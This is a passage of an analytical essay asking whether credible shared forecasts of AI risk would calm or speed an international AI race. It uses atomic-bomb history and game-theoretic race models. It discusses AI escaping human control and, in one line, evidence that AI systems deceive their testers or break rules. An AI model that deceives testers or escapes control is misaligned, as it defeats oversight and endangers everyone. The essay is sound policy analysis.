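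The atomic case is a better example of experts deciding for everyone than of rivals accepting different levels of risk. The calculations put the danger so low that hardly anyone would have objected, so the physicists never had to decide whether a 5% or 10% chance of disaster was worth taking. Researchers have no comparable calculation for AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students have proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. The blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) reports that Tegmark's calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. Even if every company accepted that method, someone would still have to decide what probability was too high.

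### Company heads who warn and continue

Some leaders of AI companies have accepted risks thousands of times higher than Compton's supposed limit. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would turn out very badly at 25%. All three companies went on to build more capable systems.

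In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that the possible benefits of AGI were so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. In the terms of the rule, this is a claim that V is very high. Anthropic has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This is a claim that N is very low, because a company that stopped would lose its influence and the danger would remain.

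Anthropic's argument depends on how its participation changes the risk of disaster. If AI carried a 25% chance of disaster without the company and a 20% chance with it, Anthropic would be right to take part, even though it was helping to build something so dangerous. But if its participation made competitors hurry and raised the risk to 30%, it should stop. A more accurate forecast of the overall risk would not settle which of these was true. The company also earns money by continuing, which gives outsiders a reason to check its reasoning.

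These companies compete with one another much as states do, and their leaders' warnings show that people can believe in a serious danger and keep going. Governments might not do the same, because a government can order every company in its country to stop, while a company that stops alone may barely reduce the overall danger.

### When the danger is high enough

Supporters of shared forecasts can reply that differences in acceptable risk matter only within a certain range. If the danger is high enough, even the government most afraid of falling behind should want to stop. In the example with limits of 4.8% and 19%, both governments would prefer a pause if they accepted a forecast above about 19%. At 25%, racing would be worth −4.25 to the government that expects subordination, which is worse than the −3 from holding back.

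Current estimates would not settle the governments' disagreement. The median expert forecast of human extinction, around 5%, would be just enough to persuade the more cautious government in the example to hold back, but it is far below the other's limit. Tegmark's 90% would be enough even for a government that scored holding back at −10. But no forecast short of certainty would stop a government that considered subordination as bad as the disaster.

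The reply also depends on the assumption that a state can avoid the danger by holding back, but a state whose rival is racing may face it either way. Suppose the danger is 25% whether one state races or both do, and that losing the race is worth −3. The state's expected result is −7.25 if it holds back and −5.75 if it joins an even race. Raising the danger to 90% makes both results much worse, but racing is still slightly better. A frightening forecast can therefore make both governments want a joint pause without giving either a reason to stop first.

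Fearon thought that two states in this position could solve the problem fairly easily by talking. He was writing about a pure trust dilemma, and his optimism would apply to AI if each government knew that the forecast risk exceeded both governments' limits. But a government that still wanted to race would have good reason to claim that it wanted to stop.

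## The case that a credible forecast would speed up the race

A forecast might also give both governments a stronger reason to race. The examples so far have changed the danger but not the value of winning. A real AI forecast would probably change estimates of both. An AI system that could escape its makers and resist every attempt to stop it would have to be extraordinarily capable, so a government that learns how dangerous the technology is also learns how powerful it is. Critics of shared forecasts expect governments to respond to the power first, because officials have long experience of rivals with better weapons and very little of losing control of a machine.

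In the earlier example, a safe win was worth 100, mutual restraint 60 and a disaster −200. Suppose a forecast raises both governments' estimate of the danger from 10% to 20%, but also convinces them that a safe win is worth 160, because the winner could dictate terms to the loser. Racing against a rival that holds back is now worth 88 (80% of 160 minus 20% of 200), up from 70 before the forecast. The highest danger each state will accept in order to race rises from about 13% to 28%. Both governments are therefore keener to race, even though they believe the danger has doubled.

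### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the history of the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium research made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable. Einstein believed that the German government was supporting such research. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funding when his friend Alexander Sachs brought him the message in October. He changed his mind the next day because he thought the United States could not risk Hitler being the only one with such a bomb.

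The immediate results were small. Roosevelt's new uranium committee advised the government to buy uranium oxide and pay for more experiments, as the Library of Congress (2020) recounts, and the first grant was about $6,000. Einstein could not tell the president how much uranium a bomb would need, what it would cost or when it might be ready.

A few months later, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), estimated in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, and would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They warned that radioactive material would drift on the wind and kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use the bomb. But they also thought the bomb would be "practically irresistible" and that no shelter could protect a large population, so the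 best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. They urged the government to start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the same thing. They realised that their own forecast could start a German programme, so they asked the government to keep it secret in case a rumour set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines".

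The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes how the memorandum went to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the British government, who had a committee look into it. This became known as the MAUD Committee (1941), and it started "with more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 it had concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It added that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" of such power.

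Winston Churchill decided to build the bomb on the strength of the MAUD report. The report also changed minds in Washington, where Roosevelt and his science advisers thought highly of the scientists who wrote it, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. One adviser, James Conant, had wanted to shelve the uranium project until after the war. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying in September 1941, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) told the president that fission bombs might dominate military action within a few years. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and cost about $2 billion.

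Roosevelt's advisers had known since 1939 that an atomic bomb was conceivable. By the end of 1941 they also had estimates of its size, its cost and when it could be ready, from sources they trusted. Supporters of shared AI forecasts want to give governments similarly specific estimates from sources they trust.

### What it took to convince Stalin

Soviet leaders had several warnings before they did much. In early 1941, V.A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar that uranium would very likely make a powerful explosive, and asked for a special laboratory (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Leading scientists in Moscow opposed the idea. That October, John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, supplied the MAUD report. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Moscow ignored it because the German army was advancing on the city and because the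 secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that information this good was a trap (Nuclear Museum, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018).

The best-known warning came from Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet forces. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that in 1942 he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He wrote to Stalin that if the West got the bomb first there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, so nobody can safely credit it with starting the Soviet programme.

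Stalin ordered a feasibility study in September 1942, after receiving intelligence about German work on a bomb, but the project stayed small. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that it probably employed no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945, and that its leaders asked for only 400 more that May. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people, including uranium miners, were working on it in some way.

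The Soviet record supports only part of the critics' case. Written forecasts led only to a modest research project, because Stalin's government doubted them or had more urgent problems. The crash programme came only after an atomic bomb had destroyed a city. A forecast would therefore have to be very credible to speed up a race. A trusted AI forecaster might be credible enough, though even an excellent forecast is less convincing than the actual use of a weapon.

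Germany had no forecast as persuasive as the MAUD report, and its leaders never made a serious attempt to build the bomb. When Albert Speer asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious. Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg misjudged how much uranium a bomb needed, did not try hard to work it out, or hid the answer.

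Germany's weak bomb effort also complicates the argument. American scientists worked so fast mainly because they feared a German bomb, and an accurate forecast of German progress would have removed much of that fear. The forecast might not have stopped them, since the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered. But a forecast of a rival's likely progress can have a different effect from a forecast of what the technology can do.

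### A correct forecast of the arms race

In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, predicted that without an international agreement a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after America first demonstrated its bomb (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee also warned against relying on a monopoly of uranium, and in 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in their zone of Germany. The committee was less accurate about the bomb itself. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test produced roughly that five weeks later.

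Franck and his colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offer to give it up if others accepted controls. They thought only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. But if no agreement was possible, they advised delaying any demonstration, so that other countries would join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". They understood that proof the bomb worked would make rivals try harder to build one, and their own demonstration would have supplied that proof.

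Groves (1945), the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, concluded from the bomb's power that America would be much safer, and world peace more likely, if the country kept its lead in atomic weapons (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

Henry Stimson may never have seen the Franck committee's report, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), and nobody gave it to Moscow as a basis for talks. The report was therefore an accurate forecast that failed to stop a race, but it was not a shared forecast.

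The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted something closer to a shared forecast. He hoped that if the Americans told Stalin about the bomb before using it, both countries would see it as a common threat and cooperate. Holloway once agreed with Bohr, but changed his mind while writing his history of the Soviet bomb. He told the Nuclear Museum that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway and might have taken the news as a threat. But he said telling Stalin could still have reduced the bitterness that followed.

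By 1946 both governments knew what the bomb could do. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a group of American officials, scientists and industrialists completed that March, set out a technical plan for controlling it. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to individual countries. If a government seized a plant, the others would have early warning. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations, which added punishments that no Security Council member could veto and let America keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, and the plan went no further.

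Baruch's changes made the plan easier for Moscow to reject, but the original would probably have failed too. The original also left the United States with its bombs and expertise during the transition. Stalin had already decided to build his own bomb as quickly as possible and to show that American bombs did not frighten him. Both governments knew the weapon was terrible, but each wanted the other to take the first risk in giving it up.

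### From AlphaGo to a call for a new Manhattan Project

Some people see a similar pattern in AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a Chinese board game that many experts had thought computers were years from mastering. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The timing is consistent with the matches having prompted the plan but doesn't prove it, since a government seeking economic growth had other reasons to invest in AI. AlphaGo was also a demonstration rather than a forecast, and it carried no warning about loss of control.

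Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series urging America to compete fiercely, is more like the MAUD report. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and expected the US government to run its own project by 2027 or 2028. He took loss of control seriously and also feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make a dictatorship permanent, but he treated both dangers as reasons for America to win.

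That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as the most capable people. The commissioners may have read Aschenbrenner, but the order of events does not show that he influenced them. Their recommendation also does not commit the government to anything. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has since repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do.

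The same researchers see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China being in such a race has been created and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour them. The researchers worry that China may feel forced to race if enough people believe the story. Chinese officials would find it harder to discount the claim that AI will decide who dominates the world if it came from a forecaster they trusted rather than from a lobbyist.

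Disbelief in superintelligence may also be preventing conflict. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them underestimate the danger of losing control but also gives them less reason to attack a rival's AI programme. A credible forecast would make them take that danger more seriously, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

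### Sharing the danger without the promise

The nuclear comparison has an important weakness. Frisch and Peierls feared that an enemy would have the bomb, and building one was a defence against that. A government cannot protect itself from losing control of its own AI by building that AI sooner. If officials understood this, a forecast of loss of control might not affect them as the MAUD report affected Churchill. But they could still treat it as a reason to race by arguing, as Aschenbrenner does, that the danger would be worse if a less careful rival built such AI first.

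Governments could try to share only alarming findings, such as evidence that AI systems deceive their testers or break rules, without revealing how capable their best systems are or how they built them. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, and it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. But success would also reduce the danger of racing. In the original example, a fall in the danger from 20% to 10% would bring back the prisoner's dilemma and make both governments more eager to race.

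An overall estimate of AI's danger is harder to share without also suggesting how much AI could offer. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of superintelligence grow with the advantage it offers, so an official could infer from a high chance of disaster that the technology would be valuable. Secrecy can also reveal that promise, as it did when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals.

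### Whether the prize is as large as it looks

A forecast could also slow the race by showing that the winner would gain less than governments expect. If the value of a safe win in the original example fell from 100 to 80 while the danger stayed at 10%, racing alone would be worth only 52, and each state would prefer the 60 it got from mutual restraint. The forecast would have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

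Researchers disagree about how large the advantage would be. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave the rival unable to retaliate. If AI systems quickly improved themselves, a small lead could also become very large before anyone caught up.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the same researchers, had already questioned this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that winning would let a country completely dominate the losers, and think the dangers of a race are much greater than its supporters admit. Spies might steal the winning system, ending the winner's lead. Even brilliant weapon designs would take time to procure and produce. Some analysts think AI could make nuclear forces easier to protect as well as easier to find. Daniel Deudney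 and Devanshu Singh, however, compare superintelligence to the powers traditionally attributed to gods. If that comparison holds, present-day guesses about its military limits may be worth very little.

A forecaster would struggle to settle this dispute because the answer depends on how well each country could hide its submarines and protect its missiles, which neither government would want to reveal. The forecaster might also correctly conclude that the advantage was decisive, and reporting that would increase the fear that drives the race.

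### When both sides are already racing

A credible forecast may do less to speed up a race in 2026 than it did in 1940. Frisch and Peierls told the British government something it did not know. American and Chinese leaders have heard for years that AI could transform the economy and the balance of power. They would probably learn more from a new forecast about AI's dangers than about its benefits, which makes restraint a more likely response.

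But a country that has already joined a race can still speed up. The Soviet Union had been working on the bomb for almost three years before Hiroshima, but only afterwards did it turn a small laboratory project into a national priority. China has a large AI industry, and if Rendall and colleagues are right that it is not yet racing to superintelligence, its government could shift far more money and people into building it.

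A forecast's effect on the race would therefore depend on what it contained. The MAUD Committee persuaded two governments partly by describing a workable method and predicting that a bomb could be ready in about two years. An AI forecast that gave a similarly near date, or identified the method most likely to work, could show each government where to spend its money and how little time it had. An estimate of the chance of losing control of AI would help them less in building it.

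## What better information does in models and experiments

Churchill and Roosevelt learned about the bomb's power, its cost and its likely date all at once, so we can't tell from their decisions how much each kind of information mattered. In a formal model, researchers can change one thing the rivals know and keep the rest of the race the same. Several groups have done this for AI and similar technologies. Economists have also run laboratory experiments in which people must cooperate to avoid a disaster, varying how much they know about it. The results suggest that knowing more about a danger usually helps rivals avoid it, but knowing more about each other can make them less careful.

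### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at half enmity, it values a rival's success half as much as its own.

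They then worked out the equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own, for different amounts of information. For two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Full enmity | Half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

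The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own. As far as each team knows, it could be far ahead, far behind or close, so cutting corners on safety will probably not change who wins. It will, however, make the team's own AI more dangerous if it does win.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. At full enmity it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.6 accepts a 70% chance of disaster if it wins. But the stronger team always wins in this model, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak.

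When both capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead at full enmity and plans a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3. The rival could now overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If its lead had been 1 or more, it could have chosen complete safety and still won.

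Enmity matters more than secrecy in this example. At full enmity, hiding the teams' capabilities from each other lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. Halving their enmity lowers it to 23% without hiding anything. Secrecy can also raise the risk. Cutting corners matters more if capabilities range only from 0 to 1. In that case, with enmity at half its full level, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

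Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information about capability can increase the danger. Every team in their model already knows exactly how its precautions affect the chance of disaster, so the result gives no reason to hide evidence that AI is more dangerous than governments think.

Their model also leaves out luck, since the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where a lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.15 higher than its rival's wins about 68% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 82% of the time if it is 10.

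Publishing the states' capabilities then makes them compete less if they are far apart, but if they are close, they cut their precautions sharply to win. In the paper's main numerical example, publicity is more dangerous than secrecy only if decisiveness is above 6. Below that, luck matters more, and close rivals gain too little from cutting precautions to justify the risk, whereas weak states still take that risk under secrecy.

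Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much a bigger effort would achieve. As the range narrowed, governments could be more confident that extra money would bring the bomb closer. If AI follows the same path, sharing information about capabilities would be safer early in the race than near its end. An AI forecaster that identified the method most likely to work would make the race more decisive, and rivals' knowledge of each other's progress could then do more harm.

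Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of the harm secrecy can do, and suggest that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented it. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that Moscow would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. But the United States kept building after that and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can't explain the whole build-up.

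The paper uses Sputnik to illustrate the danger of publicity between close rivals. President Eisenhower had been in no hurry to launch an American satellite, but he made it a priority after the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the first American satellite was in orbit by the end of January. The paper's cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they were chosen to fit the model, so they don't test it.

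The paper also finds that when states consider a disaster worse, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. This result is closer to what supporters of shared forecasts have in mind, because it concerns the danger itself. Good news about the danger could have the opposite effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents another model of risky technology races, finds that if states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can lead states to take more risks, which offsets some or all of the safety gain.

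### How much a head start is worth

Roussel and colleagues use a similar contest for their choice between pausing and racing at a 15% risk. A safe win has a payoff of 1 and loss of control has a payoff of −C. Racing also makes a state faster, which helps it more when σ, the noise in the contest, is lower. Two equal states that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one races, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), which is 68% when σ is 0.2 and 82% when σ is 0.1.

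The next table shows what one of two equal states can expect if the winner takes everything and C is 1, so that losing control is as bad as winning is good.

| What happens | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races alone | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Both states race | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| This state pauses alone | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The game is a trust dilemma when σ is 0.2. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma when σ is 0.1, because racing alone is then worth more than a mutual pause. The danger is the same in both columns. A more precise forecast of what it takes to win could therefore end a pause that both governments had wanted to keep.

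The boundaries between these games follow from two formulas. Call the risk of racing r, which is 0.15 here, and let B = r/σ. For equal states and a winner who takes everything, a mutual pause is stable if

C > (1 − e^(−B)) / 2r − 1,

and each state pauses whatever its rival does if

C > (1 − r)(e^B − 1) / 2r − 1.

When σ is 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9, as mentioned earlier. When σ is 0.2, they are 0.76 and 2.16. Halving the noise therefore requires losing control to be about twice as bad before a mutual pause is stable, and about four times as bad before a state will pause while its rival races.

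Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty about this encourages racing. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, however large σ is. A larger σ only brings the result closer to a coin toss, so σ measures doubt about who will win. Their model therefore does not show how governments would react to learning that superintelligence is possible. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so σ values of 0.2 and 0.1 would correspond to decisiveness values of 5 and 10.

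The model also defines a pause in an unusual way. When both states pause, one still wins safely, so the pause is more like slow, careful development than a halt. If a pause left nobody with superintelligence, each state might value it at more or less than 0.5.

In this model, a higher risk from racing makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but makes a state less willing to pause while its rival races. If the risk doubles from 15% to 30% and σ stays at 0.2, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of 0.29 instead of 0.76, but the C above which a state pauses against a racing rival rises from 2.16 to 3.06. At a C of 2.5, each state would therefore pause whatever its rival did if the risk were 15%, but at 30% it would pause only if it trusted its rival to do the same.

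This happens because the model assumes that a riskier race is also a faster one. A state that skips twice as many precautions gains twice the boost in speed, so a rival that pauses falls further behind. But a forecast could show both governments that the race they are already in is riskier than they thought, without changing its speed. If the risk doubles to 30% but the speed advantage stays the same, the model's equations make a mutual pause stable at any value of C, and each state pauses even against a racing rival once C is above 0.30. Information about danger alone is therefore much more helpful than the model's standard calculation suggests.

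The same equations can show the effect of other findings a forecaster might report. The table starts from the trust dilemma above, with C at 1 and σ at 0.2, and changes one thing at a time.

| What both governments learn | What they then do |
|---|---|
| Losing control is three times as bad as they thought | Both pause, whatever the other does |
| Racing is twice as risky but no faster | Both pause, whatever the other does |
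| A safe loser keeps half the value of a win | Both pause, whatever the other does |
| A small lead matters more (σ falls to 0.1) | Both race |
| One state is 0.2 ahead in capability | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

In the last case, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 44%, which makes up for the added danger. The leader does better by staying careful because it is already likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a wide gap in capability tends to calm a race once both states know about it, but here the laggard gambles because it gets nothing if it loses. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, the laggard would pause too. A government's response to learning that it is behind therefore depends a good deal on what it expects to happen to the loser.

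### Why a frightened state may still race

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, ask when two countries that already agree about the dangers and benefits of AGI would hold back from racing to build it. In their model, each country develops AI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of reaching AGI first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as loss of control or war.

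A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected benefits and incurs a cost c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a coordination game, which works like the trust dilemma. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain from accelerating is 20. If both governments estimate the cost at 10, they race. If a shared forecast raises their estimates to 30, each prefers to keep to the baseline if the other does.

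But even if the harm were 1,000, a country's best response to an accelerating rival would still be to accelerate, because here too it cannot escape the danger by holding back alone. In this model, it is never sensible for one country to stop alone, however alarming the forecast.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state will pause alone if the disaster is bad enough. A careful state still has some chance of winning, and its win would be safe, so its restraint lowers the overall danger. A forecaster could therefore help by estimating how much one country's precautions would reduce the danger while the other raced. If the reduction were substantial, each government would have a reason to be careful without waiting for an agreement.

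Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, countries earn money from the AI they already have. Suppose a country that accelerates alone gains a net 10 if AGI arrives in that round, but loses 2 in ordinary earnings if it doesn't. If the chance of arrival is 10%, the country expects to gain 1 and lose 1.8, so it keeps to the baseline. If the chance is 25%, it expects to gain 2.5 and lose 1.5, so it accelerates.

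A trusted forecast that AGI was close could therefore end mutual restraint even if it did not change anyone's estimate of the danger. The example also assumes that, until AGI arrives, states earn more by keeping a steady pace than by accelerating. If accelerating earned more, as it might for a country whose companies sell their newest models, a forecast that AGI was distant would not sustain restraint either.

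Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes dangers that accumulate on the way to AGI, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. These could create conditions for cooperation, because a danger that grows as the race continues gives countries a reason to slow down early. In the simpler model by Abraham and colleagues, countries face the harm only when AGI arrives.

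### Knowing where the danger begins

In the models, governments calculate correctly, but real people often don't. Economists have studied behavior in laboratory games about climate change. Each player in a group receives some money and decides how much to spend on cutting imaginary emissions. If the group spends too little, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers a large loss.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) used this kind of game to test which kinds of uncertainty stop people from cooperating. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold's location made cooperation collapse.

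An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten countries can each cut emissions for $1 per unit, and together they must cut 100 units to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them $50. If nine countries have cut 90 units between them, the tenth will spend $10 to avoid losing $50. It would do the same if the disaster were equally likely to cost it $25 or $75, because the average loss is still $50.

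Now suppose the required cut could be anything from 50 to 150 units, with every amount equally likely. Once the countries have cut 50 units, each further unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That unit costs the country making the cut $1 and brings it only 50 cents in benefit, so no country wants to pay, although the benefit to all ten countries together is $5. Each country therefore faces a $50 loss that the ten could have ruled out by spending $15 each. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies has turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

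Countries can still have reason to cooperate when they are slightly unsure how large a cut is needed to avert disaster. If the required cut lies between 95 and 105 units, each unit cut within that range lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth $5 to the country that pays for it. With these numbers, paying is worthwhile as long as the range is narrower than 50 units. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) reports a similar dividing line in laboratory experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg. Theory predicted that groups would succeed when they were only slightly unsure of the threshold and fail when they were very unsure, and the players' behaviour strongly supported the prediction. A small improvement in a forecast could therefore have a large effect on cooperation near that line and almost none elsewhere.

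*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold, though usually not enough to avoid disaster. When players know the threshold, their contributions closely follow what they proposed and pledged, but when they are uncertain about it, they pledge less than they proposed and contribute less than they pledged.

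Barrett was pessimistic about real climate talks. He told Climate Central that each country would have a reason to do less than was needed unless scientists could reduce doubt about the threshold to almost nothing, which he said they could never do. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell attribute the Paris Agreement's two targets, 2°C and ideally 1.5°C, to deep uncertainty about where dangerous warming begins.

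Governments could not work out where to stop AI development from an estimate that the chance of losing control is 20%. For AI, the equivalent of a known threshold would be a trusted finding that developers can control systems up to a certain level of capability but not beyond it. Two governments that wanted to avoid disaster could then agree on a limit just below that level. Neither would need to know exactly how bad the disaster would be, as long as both considered it bad enough.

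The comparison with climate has limits. Players in these games gain nothing by crossing the threshold, but a government might believe that superintelligence and victory lie just beyond an AI threshold. Crossing the climate threshold depends on everyone's emissions, whereas a single state that crosses an AI threshold may endanger everyone. A known threshold could also encourage both states to develop AI right up to the limit, where a small mistake would take one of them over it. The experiments therefore support telling governments where the danger begins, but mainly if both already want to avoid it.

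### Not knowing who will lose

Ignorance can help rivals agree. The economists Na and Shin argued in 1998 that countries may find an environmental treaty easier to reach before they learn which of them will gain most from it. A country that doesn't yet know whether it will gain more or less than the others wants terms that are fair in either case.

The earlier example with a 10% danger shows how this could apply to AI. In that example, evenly matched states each expect 25 from a mutual race and 60 from mutual restraint. Suppose a trusted forecast convinces both governments that Washington would win the race 90% of the time. Washington now expects 61 from racing and Beijing expects −11. Beijing wants an agreement more than before, but Washington slightly prefers racing to the 60 it would get from mutual restraint.

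A deal is still possible, because restraint is worth 120 to the two states together and the race is worth only 50. If they changed the terms so that restraint was worth 75 to Washington and 45 to Beijing, both would gain. But Beijing would have to accept second place, and Washington would have to believe Beijing would keep accepting it. Before the forecast, they could have agreed on equal terms, which are easier to defend at home.

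But if both governments had started out overconfident, as in the earlier example of mutual optimism, the same forecast would have corrected Beijing's mistake. So whether it helps to reveal who is ahead depends on what the two governments already believed.

### Governments that begin with different beliefs

None of these race models shows what happens when two governments start with different estimates of the danger and come to share one. Abraham and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, assume that the two governments already agree about the danger. In both models, states still race when the prize is large compared with the danger.

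Other simplifications probably make the models too optimistic. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one decision-maker, though they note that an American governing party also wants to win the next presidential election and may choose short-term policies that are bad for the country. The race in their model also ends when one state wins, but a real loser might continue and lose control of its own system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause a disaster too, both states spent less on safety, because part of the benefit of each state's precautions went to its rival.

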